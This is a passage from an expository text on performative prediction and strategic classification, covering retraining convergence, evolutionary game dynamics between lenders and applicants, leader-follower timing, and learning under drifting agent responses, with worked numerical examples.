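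The weight example shows what can happen when ρ is above 1. With three groups, the proxy's measured value is the average of a − kθ over the last three weights. An institution that refits to this value every round gets the same sequence of weights as one that faces instant responses and pools its last three datasets, so its weights converge whenever k is below 3. If the institution instead waits for all three groups to catch up, it faces the full response each time, and its weights converge only if k is below 1. When k = 2, for example, the weights converge if the institution refits every round but diverge if it waits for complete data.

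Brown and colleagues also simulated three groups of loan applicants, each a copy of the credit records that Perdomo and colleagues used. At sensitivities of 1 and 25, waiting for all groups to respond before retraining took fewer retrainings, but retraining every round converged sooner in elapsed time at every setting they tried. Accuracy was high long before the weights stopped changing. At a sensitivity of 75, accuracy improved much more slowly when the institution waited. Waiting therefore mostly just reduces computation.

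Slower groups also got worse results. At a sensitivity of 25, over the first ten rounds, the best-informed group received 2.37% more favorable predictions than the worst-informed one when the institution retrained every round, and 2.09% more when it waited. That difference is too small to clearly support Brown and colleagues' conjecture that waiting would treat the groups more equally. The gap disappeared as the rule settled, so it affects people mainly while the institution is still changing its rule.

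### Agents who remember their last response

Li and Wai (2021), in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, give individual agents memory. In each round of their main example, a few randomly chosen agents notice the current rule and take a small step from their last response towards their best response. The institution then collects one agent's record, takes one gradient step and deploys the updated rule.

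The institution's data are biased in this model because each record comes from someone still adjusting to earlier rules. Holding the rule fixed for a very long time would remove the bias, but Li and Wai prove that this isn't necessary for convergence. If ρ is below 1 and the gradient steps shrink in proportion to 1/t, the expected squared distance from the stable point also falls in proportion to 1/t, the same rate as with agents who respond instantly. Slower adaptation increases only the constant factor, though it also requires smaller initial steps.

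Shrinking steps solve the problem because the institution changes its rule less with each update. Agents who lag far behind at first can then catch up, and the bias fades. The result requires ρ < 1, so it doesn't extend to a metric with k = 3.

Li and Wai tested the method on the same credit records, with five agents adjusting in each round. Convergence was only slightly slower when agents took smaller steps towards their best response. In another experiment, they varied how many updates the institution made for each adjustment by agents. With more updates, the error fell faster per adjustment. Both experiments used a sensitivity of 0.01, the mild setting in which full retraining also converged.

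Ray and colleagues take the opposite approach and have the institution hold each decision for a whole period, so that the data can nearly settle before the next update. Their example is a city that sets parking prices once a quarter while drivers slowly change their routines. With δ = 0.2, agents need 21 steps to close 99% of the gap. The method suits an institution that wants the performative optimum, because finding it requires learning the long-run effect of a decision, which data in transition don't show.

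In the weight example with k = 3, repeated full refits diverge even if the institution waits for agents to settle before each one. Ray and colleagues combine waiting with small steps. If the institution waits until agents have settled and then moves a quarter of the way to the measured value, it lands on the stable point. They also assume a loss with enough curvature that ρ is below one half. In simulations based on data from SFpark, a pilot of demand-based parking prices, their method brought occupancy closer to the city's target while lowering prices overall. Drivers' adaptation was also simulated, so this doesn't show how quickly real drivers respond.

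An institution that knows little about how its agents adapt can also use a no-regret algorithm. Farina and Perdomo extend their result on these algorithms to data that depend on the entire history of deployed rules. The resulting mixture of rules is still stable, however long agents remember, but only for the data that this particular history produced. Another history could have led to different data.

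All of these models assume that the way agents adapt is fixed. Brown and colleagues concede that an institution has no clear way to check whether a fixed transition map exists, let alone measure its sensitivity. They suggest reading their theorems as conditional statements that simple retraining is sensible if the population doesn't react too strongly to the rule or to its own past.

### When institutions adapt too

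Several lenders usually compete for the same applicants, and each adjusts its standards while the applicants adjust their behavior. Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025) study this in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* using evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread through a population as agents adopt the more successful ones.

Their institutions choose between a moderate threshold and a strict one. Qualified applicants either do nothing or spend effort to look even better. Unqualified applicants either fake, which is cheap, or truly improve, which costs more. In the baseline version, a moderate institution can't detect faking, and a strict one accepts only qualified applicants who have made the extra effort:

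| Institution | Qualified, does nothing | Qualified, makes extra effort | Unqualified, fakes | Unqualified, improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Strict | rejects | accepts | rejects | rejects |

In the version used to study speed, 85% of applicants are qualified. An accepted applicant gains 50, extra effort or improvement costs 5, and faking costs 1. An institution earns 20 on a repaid loan, loses 50 on a default, and earns nothing when it rejects someone.

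Couto and colleagues use the *replicator equation*, in which a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. If x is the share of moderate institutions, then

rate of change of x = r × x(1 − x) × (payoff of being moderate − payoff of being strict).

The parameter r measures how fast institutions adapt relative to applicants, so at r = 5 institutions adapt five times as fast. The two types of applicant follow similar equations without r.

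This model has two stable outcomes. In one, all institutions are strict and all qualified applicants make the extra effort. In the other, all institutions are moderate and accept fakers, and qualified applicants do nothing. Unqualified applicants fake in both outcomes, even though faking helps them only in the moderate one, because their only other option is to improve, which never gets them a better result in the baseline version. Couto and colleagues find that if unqualified applicants could also do nothing, they would do so when institutions are strict, with no effect on anyone else.

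The institutions would prefer the strict outcome, where they earn 0.85 × 20 = 17 per applicant, compared with 17 − 0.15 × 50 = 9.5 when all of them are moderate. But no institution can escape the moderate outcome alone. If one became strict while the others stayed moderate, qualified applicants would have no reason to make an extra effort, so that institution would reject every applicant and earn nothing.

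The relative speed r affects which of these outcomes the system reaches, but not where they lie or whether they are stable, since it only multiplies one of the equations. Couto and colleagues ran the model from 8,000 evenly spaced starting points. At r = 1, 30% of them ended in the outcome institutions like least, the moderate one, in which fakers get loans. At r = 5, when institutions adapt faster, 52% did.

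This happens because each institution responds to current payoffs. While many qualified applicants make no extra effort, a moderate threshold is profitable, since a strict one turns away good customers. Whether it stays profitable depends on how those applicants react, and they stop making the extra effort only once more than 90% of institutions are moderate. If institutions adapt quickly, more than 90% can become moderate before qualified applicants have adjusted to the strict ones. If they adapt slowly, applicants have time to start making the effort, and a strict threshold then no longer turns away good customers.

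Solving the equations from one starting point shows how r affects the outcome. Suppose half of the institutions are moderate, 80% of qualified applicants do nothing, and half of the unqualified ones fake. At r = 1, the share of moderate institutions rises to about three quarters. By then, only about a quarter of qualified applicants still do nothing and faking has spread, so being strict becomes the better choice and all institutions become strict. At r = 5, the moderate share passes 90% while about 74% of qualified applicants still do nothing. From then on, qualified applicants have no reason to change, and the moderate outcome becomes permanent.

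### Cycles when strict institutions explain their decisions

Couto and colleagues also study *algorithmic recourse*, in which strict institutions tell rejected applicants how they could succeed. Unqualified applicants who improve can then get a loan from any institution, while strict institutions still catch fakers. In this version, half of the applicants are qualified and a repaid loan earns 10.

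From a start with every strategy equally common, the system settles with about 65% of institutions strict. All unqualified applicants improve, and all qualified ones make the extra effort. But if most institutions start out moderate and few applicants fake, the system cycles:

1. When fewer than 8% of institutions are strict, faking pays better than improving, because it saves 4 and a faker rarely meets an institution that would reject it. Faking spreads.
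2. Once more than 20% of unqualified applicants fake, moderate institutions lose more on fakers than they gain from the qualified applicants whom strict ones turn away. Institutions become stricter.
3. When the share of strict institutions passes 8%, improving pays again and faking declines.
4. When faking falls below 20%, strictness costs institutions more than it saves them. They relax, and the cycle starts again.

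Qualified applicants do nothing throughout. The cycles center on a point where 92% of institutions are moderate and 20% of unqualified applicants fake. On average, this is better than the baseline version's usual result, because most unqualified applicants improve and qualified ones don't have to spend anything.

These cycles persist when institutions adapt faster. Couto and colleagues found that raising r from 1 to 4 increased the number of starting points that lead to cycles but left the average behavior over a cycle unchanged. Their equations also imply that small cycles run twice as fast at r = 4. The cycles neither grow nor shrink, but this prediction is fragile because a slight change in how institutions or applicants adapt could make them widen or die out.

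### Why speed helps in one model and hurts in the other

Being faster helps the institution in the weight example but hurts institutions in the baseline version of Couto and colleagues' model, mainly because the two sides affect each other differently in the two models.

In the weight example, agents undermine the institution's actions. There is one stable point, and the danger is overshooting it. Frequent retraining helps because agents change little between updates, so each correction is small.

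In the lending model, when more institutions set a moderate threshold, fewer qualified applicants make an extra effort, which increases the advantage of being moderate. Strict thresholds reinforce themselves in the same way, so there are two stable outcomes, and the danger is settling in the wrong one. Institutions that adapt faster than applicants settle on whichever threshold has the higher payoff at the start, before they can see how applicants would respond.

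Another difference is that the weight example has a single institution that refits to its own data, whereas Couto and colleagues model a large population of institutions, in which each copies whatever is currently profitable and none can change the market alone. They note this difference when they compare their result with an earlier model by Zrnic and colleagues, in which a single institution that updates faster lowers the risk for both sides.

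Neither model provides evidence about how fast real institutions and agents adapt. To know whether retraining more often will help, an institution therefore has to find out whether agents' reactions push its rule back or further in the same direction, because the adaptation rate alone is not enough to predict the effect.

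## Should the institution react quickly or commit and anticipate?

In the models of gradual adaptation, each side reacts to the other's last move. A side that expects a reply can instead choose the move that works best after that reply. Which side can do this depends on who updates more often.

### The slower side leads

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the side that updates less often becomes the leader. The faster side finishes responding to each move long before the slower side moves again. The slower side therefore faces that response nearly all the time and should choose its move with it in mind, as the leader does in a Stackelberg game.

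Their example is a spam filter. If an email provider leaves a filter in place for many months, spammers can work out which messages get past it and profit from them until the filter changes. The provider leads, and it should pick the filter that does best against messages written to beat it. If the provider instead retrains every few hours while spammers rewrite their messages once a week, a message that gets past the filter on Monday morning may fail by evening. The clicks it earns over the week then depend almost entirely on the retrained filter. Spammers do best with messages that still earn clicks after the filter has adapted to them, so the spammers lead and the provider follows.

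Zrnic and colleagues cite a 2017 study of Uber drivers by Marieke Möhlmann and Lior Zalmanson as a real case of agents leading. Drivers occasionally logged off together, which made cars look scarce and raised fares, and then logged back on.

Most earlier work on strategic classification assumed that agents respond immediately, which makes the institution the leader by default. A platform with enough data and computing power can choose to lead or follow by changing how often it updates.

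### What the theory guarantees

Zrnic and colleagues divide time into *epochs*. In each epoch the slower side moves once, and then the faster side updates many times. They prove a convergence result for each order of play. Both results assume that agents' average regret shrinks to zero, meaning that over time agents do about as well as they would have with the best single action in hindsight.

If the institution updates its rule more slowly than agents respond, its average loss approaches that of the performative optimum. This requires enough agent updates in each epoch for agents to almost finish responding. The performative risk must also be convex, so that small improvements lead towards the optimum, and it must change gradually with the rule.

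If the institution is faster, the average losses of both sides approach those of the *agents' equilibrium*, in which agents choose the action that is best for them given the institution's best reply. The institution must come close to its best reply within every epoch, which it can do by ordinary training on fixed data. The performative risk doesn't have to be convex. Agents now have the harder task because they must learn from experience how the institution will reply, and their regret, measured against those replies, must shrink. Their choices must also depend continuously on what happened before.

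Both theorems describe the limit in which the faster side gets more and more updates per epoch. When the institution is the slower side, a fixed number of agent updates per epoch is enough if agents improve by gradient descent on an objective with enough curvature and start each epoch where they ended the last. This works because the institution's steps shrink over time, so agents begin each epoch almost fully adapted. The theorems don't cover the case where both sides update at similar speeds. They also assume that the institution knows how fast agents adapt, which Zrnic and colleagues think a large platform can estimate from how quickly its data drift.

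### Why following can be better than leading

*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) notes that a party that commits first can guarantee itself more than it would get if both sides moved at once. But following can be even better, because the follower knows the other side's move before choosing its own.

The advantage of reacting is easiest to see in a zero-sum game, where one side's loss is the other's gain. Suppose a spammer can use either of two tricks and an email provider's filter can block only one. The provider loses 1 if the spam gets through. If the provider commits to blocking one trick, the spammer uses the other and the provider always loses 1. If the provider chooses which trick to block after seeing the spam, it loses nothing.

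In general, let L(m, θ) be the institution's loss when agents take action m and the institution deploys θ. For any m and any θ,

lowest loss possible against m ≤ L(m, θ) ≤ highest loss possible under θ.

The left side is what the institution loses when it follows, and the right side is what it loses when it leads. Since this holds for every pair, it also holds for the m that makes the left side as large as possible and the θ that makes the right side as small as possible:

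max over m of (min over θ of L) ≤ min over θ of (max over m of L).

This is the *min-max inequality*. The two sides are equal only if the game has a Nash equilibrium. The game with two tricks has an equilibrium only if the players can randomize. If the provider blocks each trick half the time and the spammer can't predict which one it will block, the expected loss is one half in either order of play.

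### A regression in which both sides prefer agents to lead

Strategic classification is usually not zero-sum, so Zrnic and colleagues work out two standard learning problems. In the simpler one, an institution forecasts an outcome from a feature x with the rule θx, and its loss is half the squared error. Take the case of one feature with mean 0 and variance 1, and an outcome that equals the original feature exactly, so that the right weight without gaming is 1. Agents want high forecasts. They can all raise their feature by the same amount m, up to a budget B = 3, at no other cost. The institution's loss is then

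½(1 − θ)² + ½(mθ)²,

where the first term comes from using the wrong weight and the second from the inflated feature. Agents gain mθ.

If the institution leads, agents use their whole budget whatever positive weight it sets. With m = 3, the best weight is 1/(1 + 3²) = 0.1, and the institution loses 0.45. If agents lead, the institution replies to a shift of m with a weight of 1/(1 + m²), so agents have to consider how their shift affects the weight:

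| Shift m | Institution's reply θ | Agents' gain | Institution's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

When agents lead, they shift by 1 and gain 0.5 instead of 0.3, and the institution loses 0.25 instead of 0.45. Gaming less keeps the feature informative, so the institution gives it more weight, which benefits both sides.

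With a budget of 1 or less, agents use all of it whether the institution leads or follows, and the order makes no difference. As the budget grows, the loss of an institution that leads approaches 0.5, the same as if it ignored the feature, while an institution that follows still loses 0.25.

An institution that leads is already at the performative optimum, a weight of 0.1. This weight is also the stable point, because it best fits data that agents have shifted by 3. The performative optimum is the best rule only if agents respond fully to whatever the institution deploys. When agents lead, they shift by less than 3 because they expect the weight to fall, even though a shift of 3 would still be their best response to a weight of 0.5.

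That restraint depends on agents acting together. Suppose everyone shifts by 1 and the weight is 0.5. A single applicant among thousands who shifts by 3 gains 1.5 instead of 0.5 and has no noticeable effect on the weight. If all applicants do the same, the shift returns to 3 and the weight to 0.1, however fast the institution reacts. The model represents the whole population as one player, which fits drivers who log off together, or a dominant spammer, better than loan applicants.

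The example also depends on the institution being unable to subtract a constant from its forecasts. Everybody shifts by the same amount, so subtracting a constant would cancel the shift, and the institution would lose nothing whichever side leads. In the second learning problem, the institution uses logistic regression and only agents with a negative label can game, so a constant can't undo the shift. Zrnic and colleagues prove that both sides again do at least as well when agents lead as when the institution leads.

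The simulations used 100 data points and ran for 50,000 epochs. The faster side made 200 updates per epoch when agents had a fixed budget, and 100 when gaming instead had a rising cost. With a budget of 2, both sides did clearly better when agents led if 10% or 50% of agents had a positive label. The order made no difference in the long run if 90% did, or with a budget of 1. In the version with costs, the gap between the two orders shrank as the cost of gaming rose and positive labels became more common. At one epoch a week, 50,000 epochs would take about 960 years, so the simulations confirm what happens in the limit but give little evidence about what an institution would see in practice.

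Zrnic and colleagues assume that agents can't change their own speed. If they could, and both sides preferred to lead, each would try to be slower than the other. Zrnic and colleagues note that this might prevent any interaction at all.

### How far is the stable point from the optimum?

Many institutions can't update faster than the people they evaluate. A lender has to wait months to see who repays, and applicants may adapt sooner. Such an institution moves first whether it wants to or not. It can retrain until it reaches a stable point or look for the performative optimum.

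Perdomo and colleagues prove a limit on how far apart the two can be. If the loss changes by at most L_z per unit of change in the data, then

distance between θ_PS and θ_PO ≤ 2 L_z ε/γ,

where ε is the sensitivity and γ the curvature. In the biased coin example with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, L_z is 1 and γ is 2, so the limit is 0.2. The true distance is 0.083. They also limit the difference in loss, to 2 L_z ε(L_θ + L_z ε)/γ, where L_θ is the most that the loss can change per unit of θ. For the coin, L_θ is 2 and this limit is 0.44, about a hundred times the true difference of 0.004. It is too loose to be useful here, because even a forecast of 50% for every toss loses only 0.25.

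The coin with no natural lean had a stable point that maximizes the performative risk. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows how much worse than the optimum such a point can be. In a simple case of its example, the loss is θ²/2 − θz and the data respond as z = εθ. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by ε, so with ε = 0.8 it converges to 0. But the performative risk is (½ − ε)θ², or −0.3θ², which is highest at 0. An institution that starts at θ = 10 has a loss of −30. Its loss rises to −19.2 after one round of retraining and −12.3 after two, and keeps rising toward 0. The gap between the stable point and the optimum can be made arbitrarily large by allowing larger values of θ. The limit on the distance between them still holds, but when ε is above one half it is at least as large as the largest θ allowed, so it gives almost no information.

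Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk is convex when the stability ratio ρ is at most one half, if a condition called *mixture dominance* holds. Roughly, this condition requires that the data produced by a rule halfway between two others be no harder to predict than an even mix of the data those two produce. When ρ is above one half, the performative risk may not be convex. Retraining provably converges for ρ up to 1, so between one half and 1 it can reliably converge to the worst rule.

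Data that reinforce the rule cause this trouble. Gaming usually undermines the rule, and then the performative risk can be convex however strongly agents react. Miller and colleagues prove this for some *location-scale families*, in which the rule shifts or stretches the data in proportion to θ. The credit-scoring simulation, where each feature moves by εθ, belongs to this group. The coin example with μ = 0.2 and ε = −3 shows how much difference this makes. Each refit multiplies the distance from the stable point by −3, so retraining diverges. The performative risk, however, is

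0.25 − 0.4θ + 7θ²,

a simple bowl with its lowest point at θ = 0.029. An institution can therefore search for the optimum in cases where plain retraining never settles.

Anticipation also helps relatively more when gaming is heavy. With ε = −3, the loss at the stable point is 0.0025 lower than that of a constant 50% forecast, and the loss at the optimum is 0.0057 lower, more than twice the improvement. Both improvements are still small compared with the 0.04 the feature was worth before anyone reacted to the rule.

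### How a slow institution can learn to anticipate

Researchers have proposed three main ways to learn how agents would respond to rules that the institution hasn't deployed.

The institution can try small changes by deploying a rule slightly different from its current best guess, waiting for agents to respond, and measuring the loss. In the coin example with ε = 0.2, retraining leads to θ = 0.25. An institution that tries 0.20 and 0.30 finds performative risks of 0.194 and 0.184, so it should raise the weight. Refitting at 0.25 would never reveal this. Zrnic and colleagues analyze a version called gradient descent without a gradient, in which each release randomly changes all parameters at once. The institution then moves the parameters in the opposite direction, by an amount proportional to the measured loss. Single steps are often wrong, but on average they point toward lower performative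 risk.

The method needs no model of agents' behavior, but it does need a convex performative risk. Dong, Roth and colleagues used it for strategic classification in 2018 and, according to Miller and colleagues, proved convexity by assuming rational agents with particular gains and costs. The method is also slow. With d parameters, the average excess loss over T releases falls in proportion to √d/T^¼. Ignoring constant factors, reducing it to 0.1 takes 10,000 releases with one parameter and a million with ten. Small changes are also hard to measure, because halving the change halves the difference in loss, which then takes four times as much data to detect.

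**Estimating the response first.** An institution can instead use past releases to estimate how the data move with the rule. In the coin example, the first two rounds of retraining produce heads 74% of the time at θ = 0.20 and 74.8% at θ = 0.24, so each 0.01 increase in θ makes heads 0.2 percentage points more likely. If the relationship is a straight line, the institution can calculate the optimum of 0.33 without further releases.

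Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage approach that first fits a model of the response map and then minimizes the performative risk as if the model were correct. They prove that, when the rule only shifts the data, this approach needs far fewer samples than trying small changes to the rule. The Nairobi experiment similarly measured the costs of gaming first and then adjusted the rule.

*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) introduces performative gradient descent, which estimates how the data respond as the rule is updated. The method splits the slope of the performative risk into the ordinary slope, with the data held fixed, and a second part that measures how the loss changes because the rule moves the data. At the stable point of the coin example, the ordinary slope is 0 and the second part is −2 × 0.25 × 0.2 = −0.1, which matches the slope found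 by trying 0.20 and 0.30. The first few updates use ordinary gradient descent and show how the data change from one rule to the next. Every later update includes an estimate of the second part. The method requires the data to follow a known type of distribution, such as a mix of normal distributions whose averages move with the rule.

Their follow-up paper, *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021), extends the method to populations that take time to adapt. It proves convergence and reports experiments in which the method does substantially better than earlier ones.

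If the model has the wrong form, the institution ends up with the wrong rule, however much data it collects. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a 2024 result by Lin and Zrnic that separates this error from the error due to limited data, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with n examples. A rough model can still be the better choice when data are scarce.

**Ruling out bad rules.** Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) treat the search as a *bandit problem*, in which a player tries options one by one and wants to lose as little as possible while learning which is best. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why an institution has an advantage over an ordinary player. After each release it sees the whole dataset, so it can calculate what any other rule would lose on the same data. It doesn't know how far the data would move if it deployed that other rule, but the sensitivity limits this:

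performative risk of θ′ ≤ loss of θ′ on the data from θ + L_z ε × distance between θ and θ′.

Subtracting the last term instead of adding it gives a lower limit on a rule's loss. The institution can discard any rule whose lower limit is above the loss of a rule it has already tried.

Suppose the institution in the coin example deploys 0.25 and knows only that the sensitivity is at most 0.2 in either direction. Its loss is 0.1875. After this one release, it can use a version of the limit adapted to this loss to rule out every θ below 0.18 or above 0.42, about half of the possible range.

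This method doesn't need a convex performative risk, but it does need a reliable upper limit on the sensitivity. The number of releases can also grow very quickly with the number of parameters. The table compares what the proven rates imply for the three approaches:

| Approach | What it requires | Cost of halving the excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trying small changes | Convex performative risk | 16 times as many releases |
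| Estimating the response first | A model of the right form | 4 times as many examples |
| Ruling out bad rules | An upper limit on sensitivity | 8 times as many releases with one parameter, up to 4,096 times with ten |

These are worst-case rates, and an institution may do better if most rules are obviously bad. Still, an institution that releases one rule a month would need more than 800 years for 10,000 releases, whereas reaching a stable mixture of rules can take fewer than a hundred releases. A slow institution that wants to anticipate gaming will usually need a model of how agents respond.

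### Agents who look ahead

All of these methods learn from what agents do, so agents who will face the institution again have a reason to mislead it. Suppose a regular applicant could gain 1 by gaming this month, but the institution would then notice and tighten its rule, and the applicant would lose 0.3 in every later month. If the applicant values each month at 90% of the one before, the later losses are worth 0.3 × (0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 2.7 today, so the applicant does better not to game. The institution then concludes that its rule is hard to game and keeps it lenient.

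Haghtalab and colleagues study agents like this one, who know the institution's learning method and discount the future by a fixed factor, here 0.9. The factor can reflect impatience or the chance that an agent won't be around in the next round. Their remedy is for the institution to react more slowly. If the institution in the example waits n months before using what it observes, the later losses are worth 3 × 0.9^n today. This is less than 1 when n is 11 or more, so the applicant games immediately and the institution learns how easy its rule is to game.

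In general, let H = 1/(1 − discount factor), which is roughly the number of rounds that an agent cares about. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that if the institution uses only data that are at least

H × ln(H/tolerance)

rounds old, agents have almost no reason to mislead it, and every response is within the tolerance of their best immediate payoff. Payoffs here lie between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, the delay is 70 rounds. With a factor of 0.99, it is 922.

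The institution can still release a new rule in every round. The simplest way is to rotate through 70 copies of its learning method, one per round, so that each copy gets its feedback before its next turn. This wastes data because the copies don't share what they learn. A better way is to plan a batch of 70 rules and look at the responses only when the batch is over. If the institution used those responses immediately, the ones near the end of the batch would affect the next rules almost at once. It therefore alternates between two copies, and each uses the data from its own batch only after the other has had its turn. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that alternating at most doubles the institution's regret.

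The learning method must also tolerate responses that are only approximately best. For strategic classification, the method is gradient descent without a gradient, and its regret after T rounds is at most proportional to H^¼ × √d × T^¾. To reach the same average excess loss as with agents who ignore the future, the institution needs about H times as many rounds, or 10 times as many at a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 times as many at 0.99. In this setting, the institution must also know the discount factor.

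Delay matters most when the institution faces a few large agents or a coordinated group, because a single applicant among thousands barely affects the next rule and so gains little by holding back. Agents also need to be large or coordinated to lead a fast institution, but in that case the institution benefits from their restraint. In the regression example, agents who hold back because they expect the institution to respond reduce its loss from 0.45 to 0.25. Haghtalab and colleagues measure regret against the loss of an institution that leads, which is 0.45 in that example, so delaying updates there would remove a restraint that helps both sides.

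Delay also conflicts with the need for frequent retraining. In the weight example with k = 3 and agents who close a fifth of the gap per step, full refits converge only if the institution retrains at least every three steps. An institution that waits 70 rounds to use its data can't retrain that often, so it has to make small changes to its rule instead of full refits.

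## Can updating keep up when the gaming itself improves?

Waiting for agents to settle, or delaying the use of data, only makes sense if the response to a given rule stays the same. Nearly all of the theory assumes it does. Perdomo and colleagues state that the response map stays fixed, and contrast this with older work on *concept drift*, which covers data that change over time for any reason and is so general that researchers have struggled to find a common objective. Even the models of gradual adaptation assume that the way agents adapt stays fixed.

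But gaming often improves. Agents may discover a new trick or get tools that make an old one easier. In the weight example, where a proxy's measured value falls from 1 to 1 − kθ once it carries weight θ, either change would raise k. At k = 3 the stable weight is 0.25, where the proxy's measured value is also 0.25. If a new trick raises k to 4, the measured value at that weight falls to 0, and the stable weight falls to 0.2.

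An institution can test whether the response to a rule stays fixed by redeploying an old rule and comparing the new data with the old. If the data differ, a rule that was once stable may no longer be. The difference does not prove that gaming has improved, because the population may have changed for other reasons. Perdomo and colleagues argue that a stable rule removes the need to retrain, but this is true only while the response stays fixed.

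### How far behind retraining falls

Suppose that each retraining shrinks the distance to the current stable point to at most ρ times what it was, where ρ is the stability ratio, and that the stable point then moves by at most Δ before the next round. If e(t) is the distance in round t, then

e(t+1) ≤ ρ × e(t) + Δ.

The first term is what remains of the old error, and the second is the new error. After many rounds the starting error has faded, and what is left is at most Δ(1 + ρ + ρ² + ...), or

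Δ / (1 − ρ).

With Δ = 0.05, the institution trails by at most 0.1 at ρ = 0.5 and by at most 0.5 at ρ = 0.9. Even at ρ = 0, when agents don't react, it can trail by 0.05 because it fits each rule to the previous round's data.

Whether the lag gets this large depends on whether agents undermine or reinforce the rule. In the weight example with k = 0.9, they undermine it, so each refit overshoots. When the stable point moves steadily in one direction, the overshoot moves the weight in that direction too, and the lag is only 0.05/1.9, or about 0.026. If agents instead reinforce the rule, as when the outcome is 1 + 0.9θ, the lag reaches 0.5.

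New tricks may also arrive in bursts. Suppose the stable point stays still for nine rounds and then jumps by 0.5, so its average speed is unchanged. With reinforcing agents, the average lag is still 0.1 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.5 at ρ = 0.9, but the lag right after a jump is about 0.5 and 0.77, respectively. At ρ = 0.9, the institution is still 0.27 from the stable point when the next jump comes.

*Online Projected Gradient Descent for Stochastic Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2021) gives a bound of this kind for an institution that takes gradient steps towards a moving stable point. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, extend the idea to full retraining and several other ways of updating.

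### Data that change for two reasons

Lee and Zrnic's starting point is that data in practice shift partly because of the rule and partly for reasons that have nothing to do with it, such as seasons or new policies. In their model, the data in round t follow

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) × D(θ) + α_t × P_t.

Here D(θ) is the usual response map, P_t is a distribution that the rule doesn't affect, and α_t is the share of the data that comes from P_t. For a lender, P_t could describe applicants who never game but whose incomes change with the economy.

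People who don't react make retraining more stable. If α_t is the share who don't react, the factor by which each retraining shrinks the distance becomes (1 − α_t)ρ, so if half don't react, retraining converges for any ρ below 2. In the weight example with k = 1.5, full refits diverge if everybody games, but if only half do, the proxy's average measured value is 1 − 0.75θ and the weight settles at 0.571.

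But P_t can drift, and feedback then amplifies the drift twice. Suppose 90% of the data have the outcome 1 + θ and the other 10% have an outcome that falls by 0.05 per round. This directly lowers the average outcome by only 0.005 per round, but the stable point falls by 0.05, ten times as much, because 90% of the data respond to the rule. The retraining factor is 0.9, so the institution trails the stable point by ten times that movement, or 0.5. In general, the lag can be as large as the direct shift divided by (1 − (1 − α)ρ)², times β/γ, the ratio of the loss's smoothness to its curvature.

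Lee and Zrnic also measure success differently. The no-regret algorithms described earlier are judged against the best single rule in hindsight, which is a weak standard when the target moves. If the outcome is 1 in the first half of all rounds and 0 in the second, an institution that always forecasts 0.5 loses 0.25 per round, as little as any fixed rule can. An institution that followed the change would lose almost nothing. Lee and Zrnic therefore define *performative stability regret*, which adds up how much more the institution loses in each round than it would have lost at that round's stable point.

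For full retraining, they prove that this regret is at most

L / (1 − ρ_max) × (starting distance + total movement of the stable point),

where ρ_max is the largest value of (1 − α_t)ρ over all rounds and must be below 1, and L is the most that the performative risk can change per unit of θ. If the stable point eventually stops, the total regret stays finite. If it moves by Δ in every round, the bound allows an excess loss of LΔ/(1 − ρ_max) per round forever, which is the tracking bound expressed as a loss.

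The results for the two deployment schedules are less alike:

- *Greedy deployment*, which releases a rule after every example, has a useful guarantee only if the stable point's movements shrink faster than 1/t. The total movement is then finite. The proof uses steps that shrink in proportion to 1/t, and these eventually become too small to follow a target that keeps moving. Lee and Zrnic don't know whether a better proof would close the gap with the other methods.
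- *Lazy deployment*, which collects more examples before each new release, has a regret that grows with the stable point's total movement, as full retraining does, plus a term for sampling error. If the number of examples per release grows faster than t², the second term stays bounded.

The bound for lazy deployment counts releases, not days, so it makes the method look faster than it is when gaming keeps improving. If the number of examples per release grows like t², where t is the release number, the tenth release needs 100 times as many as the first. When examples arrive at a steady rate, each round lasts longer than the one before, and the stable point has more time to move.

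An institution can also try to follow a moving performative optimum by testing small changes to its rule. In one version, it releases two slightly different rules to two halves of the population and moves towards the better one. If the performative risk is convex in every round, the average excess loss goes to zero as long as the optimum's total movement grows more slowly than the square root of the number of rounds. This guarantee doesn't cover an optimum that moves at a steady rate, because its total movement grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

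Lee and Zrnic tested their stability results on credit records from 30,000 people, with simulated gaming. They added a simulated group that never games, whose average features either jumped at random every round or stayed fixed. When the features jumped, regret was smaller if the group's share of the data shrank quickly, but when they stayed fixed, regret was smaller if the share remained large. Both results match the theory, but they don't show how fast gaming or drift happens in reality, because the researchers simulated both.

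This model still leaves out improvements in gaming, because the response map D(θ) is fixed. Lee and Zrnic note that their definitions of regret work for any response map that varies over time, and the argument for the tracking bound needs only that each retraining move the rule closer to the current stable point. Outside drift moves the stable point without changing ρ, but easier gaming also raises ρ, so an institution that was keeping up can lose its tracking guarantee altogether.

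### Steadier updates trail further

An institution can dampen cycles by moving only a fraction η of the way to the refitted weight, or by pooling old data, but both make it slower to follow a moving target. With η = 0.1 and k = 3, each update leaves 60% of the error in place, so the institution trails the target by the distance the target moves in 2.5 rounds. With η = 0.05, it trails by 5 rounds of movement.

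Pooling all past data is worse, because each new dataset counts for less than the last. If k stays at 3 and the proxy's ungamed value falls steadily, the pooled weight falls only four fifths as fast as the stable point, so the gap between them keeps growing. Pooling only recent data keeps the gap constant. A window of the last four datasets, the shortest that converges at k = 3, trails the stable point by the distance that point moves in about 0.6 rounds. With a window of 40, the gap is about 5 rounds of movement.

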